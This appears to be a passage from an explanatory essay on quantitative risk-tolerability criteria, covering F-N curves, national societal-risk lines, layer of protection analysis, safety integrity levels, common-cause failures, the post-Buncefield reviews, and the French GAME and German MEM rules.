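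Martin Smith, another philosopher, proposed a solution in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2024). He would let people ignore outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, rather than judging by probability alone. An outcome is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation. A death in the random draw needs no such explanation, since someone had to be chosen, so the official could not ignore it. Lundgren and Stefánsson rejected this version too in a later paper. One difficulty is that many improbable, abnormal events can together be quite likely. A chemical plant might have thousands of possible faults that would each surprise its engineers, but the engineers would still be wrong to ignore the chance that one of those faults will occur.

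A regulator can accept these objections and still use a cut-off to decide which cases to review first. Used this way, the number is a guess about where attention will do the most good, and officials can look again if exposures accumulate or a safeguard turns out to be cheap. The objections matter much more when a company cites the same number as proof that it doesn't need to do anything.

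## How are limits set for accidents that kill many people at once?

Regulators usually set these limits as a line on a graph that shows the highest tolerable frequency for accidents of each size. The line slopes downwards because larger accidents have to be rarer. A regulator has to choose the line's starting point and slope. Britain took its starting point from a political decision about one petrochemical complex. The slope depends on whether 100 deaths in one accident are worse than 100 deaths in separate accidents, and people still disagree about that.

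Limits on individual risk don't account for how many people one accident could kill. In 1992 HSE gave the example of a supermarket near a hazardous site. The risk to any one shopper is very small, but a major accident would be a disaster because the shop is full of people. In its planning advice, HSE therefore treated a shop with 100 people at peak times like ten houses.

### Farmer's line

The limit line comes from F. R. Farmer, a safety expert at the UK Atomic Energy Authority. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that Farmer thought it arbitrary to judge reactors by a few selected accidents, and in 1967 proposed considering the whole range. He plotted the size of a release of iodine-131, a radioactive isotope, against the yearly probability he would permit. He bent the line to make large releases rarer still, because he believed the public was more averse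 to one large accident than to many small ones. Beattie (1975) later calculated the highest risk that a reactor keeping to the line would pose to any member of the public, and suggested it would be negligible.

Farmer's line applied to one accident sequence at a time. He estimated the total risk by assuming that only a few sequences would come near the line, according to *On Limit-Line Curves in Risk Evaluation*, a letter in a nuclear engineering journal. But the line doesn't guarantee this. If it permits a certain release once in 10,000 years, a reactor could have twenty sequences that each cause that release once in 20,000 years. Every sequence would meet the limit, but the release would happen once in 1,000 years. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) distinguished limits on single sequences from limits on cumulative frequency, which cover all accidents above a given size. Regulators generally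 use cumulative limits for deaths.

### Building an F-N curve

An F-N curve shows, for each number N, the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. Suppose a chemical site could have four kinds of accident. The figures are invented, and the frequencies are per million years.

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Frequency | Frequency of N or more deaths (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire in the loading bay | 2 | 1,000 | 1,140 |
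| Explosion of a storage tank | 20 | 100 | 140 |
| Toxic cloud over nearby houses | 80 | 30 | 40 |
| Toxic cloud over the town centre | 300 | 10 | 10 |

An analyst fills in the last column by starting with the deadliest accident and adding up the frequencies while moving up the table. For example, accidents that kill 80 or more people happen 30 + 10 = 40 times in a million years. Splitting one accident into several rarer variants doesn't change the total, because it includes them all. Engineers plot the results on logarithmic scales, where each step along an axis is a tenfold change.

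A criterion line is a ceiling for this curve. Its usual formula is

F(N) = C / Nᵃ

where C is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and the exponent a determines how steeply the line falls. If a = 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times rarer. Every point on the line then has the same frequency multiplied by deaths, as Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, points out. If a = 2, an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be a hundred times rarer, which is a strong aversion to large accidents.

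### The criteria that regulators have used

In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, report that HSE guidance from 2012 extended this single point into a line with an exponent of 1, which makes C equal to 50/5,000, or 0.01. The guidance also drew a second line a hundred times lower, below which the risk is broadly acceptable.

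British nuclear sites have a separate target for accidents that kill 100 or more people. The Dutch limit for nuclear plants, which Gordon and colleagues also list, is 1 in 1,000 divided by N squared, where N is the number of deaths, and it applies to accidents with more than ten deaths. Hong Kong's planning guidelines for hazardous installations set the limit at 1 in 1,000 a year divided by N. Under those guidelines, a site is also unacceptable if an accident there could kill more than 1,000 people, unless the frequency of such an accident is below 1 in a billion a year.

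| Criterion | Exponent | Ceiling for 100 or more deaths, per year |
|---|---|---|
| British industrial sites | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Hong Kong | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| British nuclear sites | None (single point) | 1 in 100,000 (level); 1 in 10 million (objective) |
| Netherlands | 2 | 1 in 10 million |

The invented site would pass the British test for industrial sites. Its cloud over the town centre happens 10 times in a million years, and the ceiling for 300 deaths is 33. The Dutch formula sets the ceiling at about 0.011, so the site's frequency would be about 900 times too high. The criteria do not all count the same deaths. The Dutch nuclear formula includes only early deaths from high radiation doses, whereas HSE's 1992 reasoning about reactors also included cancers that develop years later.

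The Netherlands no longer relies on the formula for chemical sites and other hazards outside the nuclear sector. The formula had been an "orientation value", which local authorities could exceed if they gave reasons. Under the Environment and Planning Act, in force since January 2024, they instead use "attention areas" around each hazardous site, one each for fire, explosion and toxic gas. These are the areas where an accident could harm people indoors unless their buildings have extra protection. Authorities must still consider group risk there, for example by keeping homes out or requiring stronger buildings, but they do not have to compare an F-N curve with a national line.

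### From Canvey Island to a national criterion

The British figure comes from a study of Canvey Island, a cluster of petrochemical plants on the Thames estuary. HSE was responsible for the study, which followed questions at a public inquiry, but Farmer's organisation, the Atomic Energy Authority's Safety and Reliability Directorate, did most of the work. According to *Respective Risks of Different Energy Sources*, the first report, published in 1978, put an individual's risk of death near the existing plants at 530 in a million a year, and at 130 in a million after improvements. Even the lower figure is slightly above the limit of 1 in 10,000 that HSE later set for the public.

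After the improvements, the estimated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties was about 1 in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. An official committee on dangerous substances then used this judgement as its benchmark for ports, roads and railways that handle similar materials.

HSE has reported the benchmark in two ways. In 1992 it described the committee's limit as 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year. The 2001 criterion has the same frequency but only 50 deaths, which makes it ten times stricter when the exponent is 1. HSE traced both figures to Canvey, but did not mention the first when it explained the second. Whichever is right, the criterion depends on one decision about plants that already existed and would have been expensive to move or close.

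HSE also drew on the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding. Its designers had to keep the chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. From this and Canvey, HSE inferred in 1992 that Britain tolerates a risk of major disaster of up to 1 in 1,000 a year when it has little choice, and aims for 1 in 5,000. It thought people could reasonably demand a lower risk from nuclear power, which the country can choose not to have. In 1988 it had suggested a limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for a whole programme of reactors, but by 1992 it preferred a limit for each plant. Ten sites at today's level of 1 in 100,000 a year would together reach the 1988 figure.

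*Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009) reports that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the criterion. HSE made the estimates between 2001 and 2004, using information from the companies that ran the sites. HSE's *Societal risk seminar* (2009) says that about 55 sites were likely to need new policies. One reason sites can exceed the criterion is that HSE's planning advice considered each new development separately and ignored the people already living nearby, so the small risks added by each housing estate could build up to a large one.

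Exceeding the line had few direct consequences. Most respondents to a 2007 government consultation wanted societal risk to count in planning decisions and in safety measures at the sites, and HSE ran trials around seven sites. But by 2018, Stanley and colleagues reported, there was still no agreement to use it in local planning. They also noted that the 2012 guidance had replaced "intolerable" with "uncomfortably high", probably because HSE's policy was not to force companies to reduce a risk on this ground.

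### Should large accidents count for more?

Farmer believed that people mind one accident with 100 deaths more than 100 accidents with one death each. If so, the exponent should be above 1. Disasters can also do harm that a count of deaths leaves out. HSE's *Understanding and responding to societal concerns* quotes the agency's view that some hazards threaten the institutions responsible for protecting people, including Parliament and the government, because an accident could provoke a political reaction.

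Evidence that the number of deaths drives this reaction is weak. A literature review for HSE, which O'Donnell summarizes, found little sign that the public is averse to multiple deaths as such. People cared more about whether they dreaded the type of accident, whether a company or the government was to blame, and whether the accident seemed to be a sign of more to come. One of HSE's own examples fits this finding. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres, although few people had died in such activities and HSE normally reserves licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. A formula based only on the number of deaths would not have predicted such a strong response to four deaths.

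Opponents of aversion argue that each death should count equally. Under the Dutch formula, an accident that kills 100 people may happen at most once in 10 million years, an average of one death per 100,000 years. An accident that kills 1,000 may happen at most once in a billion years, an average of one death per million years. The formula therefore gives the potential victims of the larger accident ten times more protection, and the money this costs might save more lives elsewhere.

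Supporters can reply that the extra protection also prevents evacuations, ruined land and political upheaval. It would be better to estimate these harms directly, because they do not rise consistently with the number of deaths, as the long evacuation around Fukushima showed. A second review for HSE found some support for considering aversion in the final decision, but the balance of opinion was against building it into the numbers, which is consistent with Britain's exponent of 1.

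### An inconsistency in the lines themselves

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, raised a problem that arises even without aversion. They argued that two systems which are each just tolerable should also be just tolerable when someone assesses them together, and proved that criterion lines can break this rule. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give a numerical example with the line F = 1/N:

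- System 1 has an accident with 10 deaths once in 10 years. The ceiling for 10 deaths is 0.1 a year, so it is exactly on the line.
- System 2 has an accident with 100 deaths once in 100 years. The ceiling for 100 deaths is 0.01 a year, so it is also exactly on the line.
- Together they should have twice the allowance, or 2/N. Accidents with 10 or more deaths happen 0.11 times a year against a ceiling of 0.2, and those with 100 or more happen 0.01 times against 0.02.

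The pair uses at most 55 per cent of its allowance, although each system uses all of its own. If both had accidents 50 per cent more often, each would be intolerable separately, but the pair would be tolerable because it would use only 83 per cent of its allowance. A company could then make two intolerable plants tolerable by having them assessed as one. If the pair instead kept the original ceiling of 1/N, two tolerable systems would become intolerable when combined, because their combined frequency of 0.11 is above the ceiling of 0.1.

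This happens because the test depends only on the point where the curve is highest relative to the line. Suppose one site has a single possible accident that exactly meets the British line. It will cause 0.01 deaths a year on average. Another site, whose curve follows the line from 1 death to 1,000, will cause about 0.075. Both sites are equally tolerable under the test, but a third site whose only possible accident is 10 per cent over the line would fail it, although it would cause 0.011 deaths a year.

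Evans and Verlander would instead score each accident by the harm it does, multiply the score by the accident's frequency and add up the results. The total for two systems combined is then the sum of their separate totals. Regulators would still have to decide whether to reflect aversion to large accidents by giving them disproportionately high scores.

O'Donnell acknowledges the objection, notes that I. L. Hirst considered it in 1998, and still describes F-N curves as the generally accepted way to present societal risk. A curve shows whether the danger comes from frequent small accidents or rare large ones, which a single total hides. Totals that include aversion can also be manipulated. If the score is the square of the number of deaths, a development that exposes 100 people scores 10,000, but splitting it into ten applications for 10 people each reduces the total to 1,000. (Planners can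 prevent this by including everyone already there in each assessment.) HSE defended the method more modestly in 2001, calling it helpful "in the absence of much else" if people used it sensibly. These are good reasons to draw the curve, but they don't justify rejecting or approving a site just because its curve crosses a line. HSE described its criteria as guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks.

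### Extending the lines to the whole world population

No regulator intended these lines for an accident that could kill everyone. HSE limits its criterion to major industrial sites and warns that it may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The formulas still give an answer for any N, including the world population of about 8 billion:

- **British line, a = 1:** 0.01 ÷ (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹², or about 1 in a trillion a year.
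- **Dutch line, a = 2:** 0.001 ÷ (8 × 10⁹)² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year.

The British result allows one such event in 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe. The Dutch result is stricter by a factor of 80 billion. At 50 deaths, where both formulas apply, they differ by a factor of only 500, and the difference in their exponents accounts for the remaining factor of 160 million. Even a small change in the exponent matters at this scale. In 1980 the American reactor safety committee raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. A line through the British point with that exponent would allow about 3 such events in 100 trillion years, about 40 times fewer than the British line.

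Accident records can't show which exponent is right, because they record how often accidents happen, and the exponent expresses how much worse people consider a larger accident to be. There is also no record of accidents that kill billions of people, whereas HSE could count chemical accidents that killed 100 or more, which happened about once every four years worldwide.

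## How do chemical companies turn a tolerable frequency into safeguards?

Engineers estimate how often an accident would happen with a plant's existing safeguards and compare that estimate with the frequency the company will tolerate. If the estimate is ten times too high, they add a safeguard that fails no more than once in every ten times it is needed. The arithmetic takes a few minutes, but it is valid only if the safeguards fail independently of one another. In the United States, the company usually chooses the tolerable frequency itself.

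### Who chooses the tolerable frequency

American federal rules require chemical companies to analyse their hazards, but do not say how rare an accident has to be or require the analysis to state any frequency. When Congress ordered the rules in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, it specified minimum contents such as written safety information and a workplace hazard assessment, according to *Process Safety Management* from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. AIHA (2023), an association of workplace health specialists, lists the methods of analysis companies may choose from, which range from a simple checklist to a fault tree. The text published in the eCFR also requires employers to consult their employees about the analyses and let them see the results.

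New Jersey is an exception because its chemical accident rules include a numerical criterion. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, calls the criterion "seriously flawed" and advises other regulators not to copy it. According to a filing with the CPUC, California's utilities regulator, regulators in other industries typically set a baseline first, and companies then add their own measures.

*Choosing Appropriate Quantitative Safety Risk Criteria* (Jones and Frank, 2009) reports that some chemical companies rely on British or Dutch public criteria and others have developed their own. Much of the guidance comes from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). AIChE's *Guidelines for Developing Quantitative Safety Risk Criteria* (2009) collects examples from bodies such as NASA and the International Maritime Organization. The publisher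 also advertises the book as a way to reduce legal liability. This gives companies a reason to use the same guidance, but it isn't evidence that the numbers are right.

In the 1970s, the British company ICI published an early criterion based on deaths per 100 million hours at work, roughly the working lifetimes of 1,000 people. Gibson's *The Quantitative Measurement of Process Safety* gives the chemical industry's rate as about 3.5. ICI's Mond division found that chemicals and processes caused only about half of its own cases, while falls and similar accidents caused the rest. It set a target of 2 for all process hazards together. When engineers assessed a single hazard and might not have found the others, the target was 0.4, about a tenth of the industry's rate. At 2,500 working hours a year, 0.4 is an annual risk of death of 1 in 100,000 for each worker. Gibson acknowledged that the division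 chose the figure of 2 "subjectively", aiming to improve on a record it already considered good.

More recent criteria are usually stricter for accidents that would kill more people. For a single accident scenario, Nicholls and Smith (2020), in *Confusion over Risk Criteria*, recommend the following targets, which they had proposed with colleagues two years earlier.

| Harm | Existing plant, per year | New plant, per year |
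|---|---|---|
| Injury (counted as 0.1 deaths) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 death | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 deaths | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 10 deaths | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |

These targets come from the two British lines for societal risk, which are 0.01/N and 0.0001/N a year for a whole site. Nicholls and Smith assume that ten scenarios threaten the same people, so they divide both lines by ten to get 0.001/N and 0.00001/N for each scenario. New plants aim for the lower of these. Existing plants aim for 0.0001/N, midway between them on a logarithmic scale, which leaves room for precautions that are hard to quantify.

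The assumption of ten scenarios serves the same purpose as aviation's assumption of a hundred failure conditions, and is just as uncertain. If a new site had forty scenarios that could each kill one worker, and each just met its target, their total would be 1 in 2,500 a year, four times the lower line. Baybutt (2012), in *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria*, argues that a criterion for one scenario is meaningless until the company has divided a limit for the whole site among all its scenarios. The company has to identify every scenario to know how many there are, but it could then add up their risks and would not need a separate target for each.

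Nicholls and Smith often see analysts skip this division and compare a single scenario with the British limit on a worker's risk of death from a whole site, which is 1 in 1,000 a year. A scenario with a 1 in 2,000 chance a year of killing a particular worker would pass, but ten such scenarios would expose the worker to five times the limit.

The company that pays for the safeguards also decides how rare an accident must be, and a laxer target saves it money. Gibson recognised this conflict of interest when suggesting how much ICI should spend to save a life. A figure of £100,000 seemed defensible, since road planners were using £39,300. But Gibson expected critics to say "inevitably" that the industry was increasing its profits at the expense of employees' lives, and so suggested a range of £100,000 to £1 million.

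Gibson argued for using a criterion because a company that tries to eliminate one stubborn risk at any cost has less to spend on the others. *Process Safety and Chemical Security*, a conference paper, adds that companies with defined criteria can judge all their plants consistently, while those that improvise may overspend on some hazards and miss others. Both are good arguments for a fixed number, but they would apply equally if a regulator chose it. Copying a public criterion reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because the company still picks which one to copy. For accidents with 100 deaths, the Dutch formula is a thousand times stricter than the British line.

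### One cause and one consequence

Most companies compare a plant with its target using layer of protection analysis, which chemical engineers developed in the 1990s. An analyst takes one cause and one consequence at a time, estimates how often the cause occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails. The result is the estimated frequency of a single path through the kind of event tree that nuclear analysts draw.

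Suppose that a controller at a new plant fails once in 10 years and lets the pressure in a vessel rise. If nothing stops it, the vessel bursts and kills one worker, so the target is 1 in 100,000 a year. A relief valve, which opens by itself at high pressure, fails once in 100 demands. An alarm also alerts an operator, who should shut off the feed but fails to do so once in 10 demands. The frequency of a burst is

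1/10 per year × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/10,000 per year.

This frequency is ten times the target, so the company needs another safeguard that fails no more than once in 10 demands. If a blocked outlet could also burst the vessel, the analyst would repeat the calculation for that cause and add the results. If the second cause were equally frequent and had the same safeguards, the total would be 20 times the target.

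The multiplication is easy to abuse, because every additional safeguard on the list makes the plant look safer. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, quote four conditions from IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industry:

- The safeguard's purpose is to prevent this particular event or limit its harm.
- It has no potential cause of failure in common with any other safeguard in the calculation.
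- Its designers have dealt with both random breakdowns and design errors, so that people can count on it to work.
- Inspectors can check it regularly, for example by testing it.

A safeguard also has to include everything needed to stop the accident. An alarm helps only if its sensor works, the operator responds and the valve closes. If the alarm equipment and the operator each fail 1 time in 10, the whole response fails 19 times in 100 (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). In the example this would nearly double the frequency of a burst, so the 1 in 10 assigned to the operator has to include equipment failures as well.

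The standard limits the reliability that companies can claim for the ordinary control system, which runs the plant from day to day. Unless the system meets the safety standard, analysts may not assume that dangerous failures are rarer than one in about eleven years, so one in 10 years is close to the lowest rate they can claim. They can count the system as reducing a risk by a factor of ten at most. In the example, they cannot count it as a safeguard at all, because its failure causes the pressure to rise.

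Analysts may also multiply by the probability that the failure leads to a death, such as the chance that escaping gas ignites or that someone is nearby. If the worker spends only a tenth of the time near the vessel, this would close the gap without new equipment. The step is legitimate if the target is for deaths rather than burst vessels, but it fails if the worker comes over to investigate the rising pressure.

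### Turning the gap into a safety integrity level

The company in the example closes its gap with an automatic trip, made up of a pressure sensor, a small computer and a valve that cuts off the feed. IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, sorts such safety functions into four safety integrity levels, each ten times more demanding than the one before.

| Level | Rare demands: probability of failure per demand | Frequent demands or constant use: dangerous failures per hour |
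|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A gap of 10 calls for level 1. The level requires a failure probability below 1 in 10 demands, so a trip at exactly 1 in 10 would meet the target but not qualify for the level. The level is also too coarse to specify the trip by itself. If the gap were 50, the trip could fail at most once in 50 demands, and only some level 1 trips would be that reliable.

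The middle column applies to functions that face no more than one demand a year. A trip can be broken for months without harm if the pressure stays normal, so engineers measure the chance that it fails when the pressure rises. A function that constantly holds a reaction at a safe temperature is always in use, so engineers count its dangerous failures per hour. The two scales differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year. If a trip faces one demand a year and fails once in 10 demands, it allows one accident every ten years, or about 10⁻⁵ per hour.

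Even specialists can confuse the two columns. In *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, Redmill (2000) gives an example in which equipment fails dangerously 10⁻² times an hour and the tolerable frequency is 10⁻⁹ an hour. Redmill concludes that the protection system can be allowed to fail 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which is level 2. But dividing one hourly rate by another gives a probability of failure per demand, so the system could fail only once in 10 million demands. That is a hundred times lower than the lowest failure probability in level 4's range.

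### Calculating hardware and prescribing software

Engineers can calculate the reliability of simple hardware because its parts fail at rates they can record. Suppose the trip suffers a hidden dangerous failure once in 25 years, and mechanics test it every year. A failure stays hidden for half a year on average, so the trip is out of action for 0.5/25 of the time and fails on 1 in 50 demands, which is within level 1. If mechanics test it only every five years, it fails on about 1 in 10 demands, which leaves no margin.

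Design and software errors do not come from wear, so engineers cannot calculate their rate in this way. IEC 61508 instead sets how carefully developers must work at each level, as aviation's software standard does. Level 1 requires sound basic practice, such as a quality system, documented decisions, thorough checking and independent assessment. Higher levels add more rigorous techniques.

HSE introduced integrity levels as an alternative to probabilities for software. IEC 61508 later attached failure rates to the levels. Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, finds "no technical basis" for the implied link between the prescribed techniques and those rates. One reason is that larger programs contain more errors. Good commercial practice leaves about 3 errors per 1,000 lines of code, so the same techniques might leave 3 errors in a 1,000-line program and 3,000 in a program with a million lines.

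Bishop tested the link on a real safety-related system of 200,000 lines of code, which its developers had written by a process that complied with level 1. The developers found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained, and used a worst-case formula to convert them into a failure rate. Testing will probably reveal a fault that causes frequent failures, and a fault that very rarely causes failures does little harm. The worst fault is therefore somewhere in between, and after T hours of testing it adds at most 1/(2.718 × T) failures per hour. After 1,060 hours of final testing, the system might fail dangerously as often as once every 1,440 to 2,880 hours, while level 1 allows no more than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

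In use, the system ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the worst case was probably too pessimistic. But even Bishop's most generous estimate, 14,000 hours between dangerous failures, was only a seventh of what level 1 requires. The system was still safe enough for its purpose because other safeguards limited the harm from its failures. One system is too little evidence to tell how often level 1 software falls short of its band, though Bishop says data from other level 1 projects look similar.

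Johnson, in *Safety Integrity Levels*, calls the underlying argument circular, because developers who cannot measure the software's failure rate also cannot tell whether the process worked. Redmill accepts that a careful process increases confidence, and objects only when people treat it as proof that the system has reached its safety integrity level. Process requirements also give developers something definite to do, and Redmill has no measurable alternative for complex software.

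### What the level leaves out

Redmill's other complaints are mostly about how people use safety integrity levels (SILs). Suppliers advertise a "SIL 3 pump", although a level belongs to a safety function in a particular plant. A pump stopping might be harmless in one plant and dangerous in another. For the same reason, a system that worked well at level 2 in one place may be unsuitable for a level 2 function elsewhere. Redmill also heard someone claim that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3" under IEC 61508. Only a British defence standard allowed such combinations, and it had strict rules on independence.

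A reliable safeguard can also create hazards. A system that smothers fires with gas might release it into a room full of people when there is no fire. The level covers how rarely a system fails but leaves out other qualities that matter for safety, such as how long the system takes to recover. Redmill describes an air traffic control system that crashed during testing after a momentary loss of power. It took about an hour to restart, and during that time controllers had only an old radio system for talking to pilots.

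The level can also conflict with the British duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Engineers fix the level when they write the specification, before they know what each design would cost. If they later find that a better trip would cost little more, the law may require it even though the specification does not. Redmill concludes that the levels are convenient shorthand, and that engineers could work directly from the required failure rates instead.

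### When two safeguards share a cause of failure

The calculation for the vessel assumes that the operator's response and the trip fail independently. If both rely on the same pressure sensor, a single fault can disable them together. Engineers often represent such common-cause failures with a beta factor, the share of a safeguard's failures that also disable the other one. Suppose beta is 10 per cent and each safeguard fails once in 10 demands:

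- Shared failures disable both with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
- Separate failures coincide with a probability of about (0.9 × 0.1)² = 0.0081.
- Both safeguards therefore fail in about 0.018 of demands, instead of 0.01.

The vessel now bursts about 1.8 times in 100,000 years, nearly twice the target. Improving the rest of the trip would not fix this, because the shared failures alone account for as many bursts as the target allows.

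Identical equipment is especially vulnerable to shared failures. Suppose the company installs a second relief valve instead of the trip. If the valves fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 demands and the vessel bursts once in a million years, ten times better than the target. With a beta of 10 per cent, perhaps because the same sticky deposit can block both, the pair fails about once in 925 demands. The vessel then bursts slightly more than once in 100,000 years, which just misses the target. A third identical valve would barely help, since the deposit could block that one too. Few plants have enough double failures to measure beta, so engineers usually estimate it from how similar the parts are and how well the design separates them.

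Human errors may not be independent either. Chambers and Pearson describe an analysis in which one operator read a tank's level gauge and a second checked the reading by dipping the tank. The analyst gave each operator an error probability of 1 in 1,000 and multiplied the two to get 1 in a million. But colleagues at the same site tend to rely on each other. If the second operator misses one in ten of the first one's mistakes, the combined probability is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the analyst's figure. British guidance warns that a second check may bring little or no improvement.

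### The reviews after Buncefield

In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour exploded. A task group of regulators and companies then proposed that similar depots all use layer of protection analysis to decide how reliable their overfill protection should be. Operators had until June 2007 to complete their assessments. Regulators reviewed a sample and found fundamental errors, according to a draft paper by UKOPA (2008), an association of British pipeline operators.

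HSE gave 15 of the analyses to its research laboratory. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) examined seven in detail and tabulated the data from all 15 in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. For each of the seven, they checked the risk target, causes, safeguards and conclusions. They worked only from the documents, without visiting the sites, and warned that some of their comments might therefore be wrong.

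All 15 analyses took data from tables in the standard without adequate justification, and none explained how the analysts had identified the possible causes. The estimated frequency of those causes ranged from once in about 4,000 years to nearly 12 times a year, a factor of 50,000. Some of this difference is real, since the lowest figure covers 14 ethanol deliveries a year at one site and the highest covers 192 petrol deliveries at another. Some is bookkeeping, because certain analysts had already deducted the effect of human checks from the frequency, while others counted all the initial mistakes. But several analysts had also split a cause into small steps and multiplied them as if they were independent. One calculated the risk that a ship would deliver too much ethanol:

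14 deliveries a year × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0000014 per year.

That is once in about 700,000 years. The last factor, for an operator who monitors the delivery, may have appeared again in the list of safeguards.

Double counting was common elsewhere. Analysts used a site's small staff to argue that nobody would be near the explosion, and again to argue that nobody would die. One company counted staff training and emergency procedures as separate reductions in risk, which together made the accident look ten times rarer. The reviewers said neither belonged in the calculation. Another company put the chance of missing an overflow at 1.9 per cent, relying on gas and liquid detectors that it had not yet installed. Without them, the reviewers would not accept a figure below 75 per cent.

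Many of the analyses failed to show that the safeguards were independent. Often the same level gauge or computer seemed to serve more than one safeguard. In 11 of the 15 analyses, both main safeguards depended on an operator responding to an alarm. Only one analyst had tested how much the result changed when an assumption changed.

The reviewers thought some of the figures were too cautious, so not every mistake favoured the company. Most of the analyses also recommended better protection. One company calculated that it needed no further protection, but the reviewers found possible errors that could change the result, and the company later decided to install a level 2 system. The sample was small and covered one type of accident, so it can't show how common such errors are across the chemical industry.

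In 2009 the Process Safety Leadership Group, a group of industry and regulators, published detailed guidance called *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which has a long appendix on applying the method to tank overflows. Regulators then asked the 50 British sites with tanks of this kind for new analyses. In a second review, Chambers and Pearson found more supporting evidence in some of these analyses, but many of the old problems remained. Analysts still multiplied the probabilities of dependent events as if they were independent. Many also took the probability of ignition from a study of blowouts on offshore platforms, which has little bearing on a cloud of petrol vapour spreading over a tank farm. One engineer did not know where the company's figures for human error came from, only that the company had always used them.

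The Major Incident Investigation Board, which investigated the explosion, had also recommended a remedy that depended much less on these calculations. It wanted depots like Buncefield to prevent overfilling with an automatic system that was physically and electrically separate from the ordinary tank gauge.

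## Can a new system be judged against the risks people already bear?

A new system can be judged against existing risks if a comparable system exists, its safety record is known and acceptable, and the new system replaces it rather than adding to it. French regulators judge new metros and trams this way. A German criterion compares the risk from a new technology with the death rate of older children, the age group least likely to die. Both treat existing risk as a guide to acceptable risk, as Starr did. AI developers make a similar comparison when they ask how much danger a model adds to what is already available, but the models they compare it with may never have met any standard of acceptable risk.

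### At least as good overall

The French rule is called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"). French law now uses the word "equivalent" instead of "good", so the official abbreviation is GAME. STRMTG, the state service that oversees the safety of metros, trams and cable cars, traces this requirement for urban lines to a May 2003 decree. As STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) explains, a 2017 decree requires the overall safety of every new or modified system to at least match the existing level or that of systems providing a comparable service.

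"Globally" means that designers may make one part of a system less safe if they compensate elsewhere. Suppose an existing metro line would cause 10 deaths a century from collective accidents, such as collisions and derailments, and 40 from individual accidents, such as trains hitting or dragging people. A new line could have weaker brakes if better signalling kept deaths from collective accidents at 10 or below. But STRMTG does not let designers offset a higher risk of collective accidents with a lower risk of individual ones. A line with 15 deaths from collective accidents and 20 from individual ones would fail, even though total deaths would fall from 50 to 35. STRMTG justifies this by the severity of collective accidents and their effect in the media, so the rule includes the disputed aversion to large accidents.

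Designers are also not allowed to count the lives saved when people switch from cars to a new line. Suppose driving is ten times as dangerous as taking a tram, and half of the new line's passengers used to drive while the other half took trams. The new line could then be 5.5 times as dangerous as existing trams without increasing its passengers' total risk. STRMTG excludes such gains because counting them would steadily lower the standard for public transport.

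The reference system used for comparison must have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect. It must also resemble the new system in function and operating conditions. A new metro must therefore be compared with an existing metro. Because matching an unsatisfactory system is not enough, designers must also identify where the reference falls short of current standards, then close or justify each gap.

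Two years without a serious accident are weak evidence about how often such accidents happen, because a system that averages one every 20 years has a 90 per cent chance of getting through two years without one. The assessment therefore depends heavily on the technical standards and the analysis of differences. STRMTG considers a purely numerical demonstration unsuitable for a whole transport system, because too many factors affect its safety. Some parts, such as the layout of a tram line through a particular town's traffic, have no useful reference, so designers have to rely on recognised standards or analyse the risks directly.

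### A twentieth of a child's risk

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), the German criterion, doesn't require an earlier system. Endogenous mortality is the rate of death from natural causes. It is lowest in late childhood, at about 2 in 10,000 a year according to the criterion. The idea is that a new technology should not noticeably increase even this risk. Engineers assume that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems and allow each system a twentieth of the rate:

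2/10,000 ÷ 20 = 1/100,000 per person per year.

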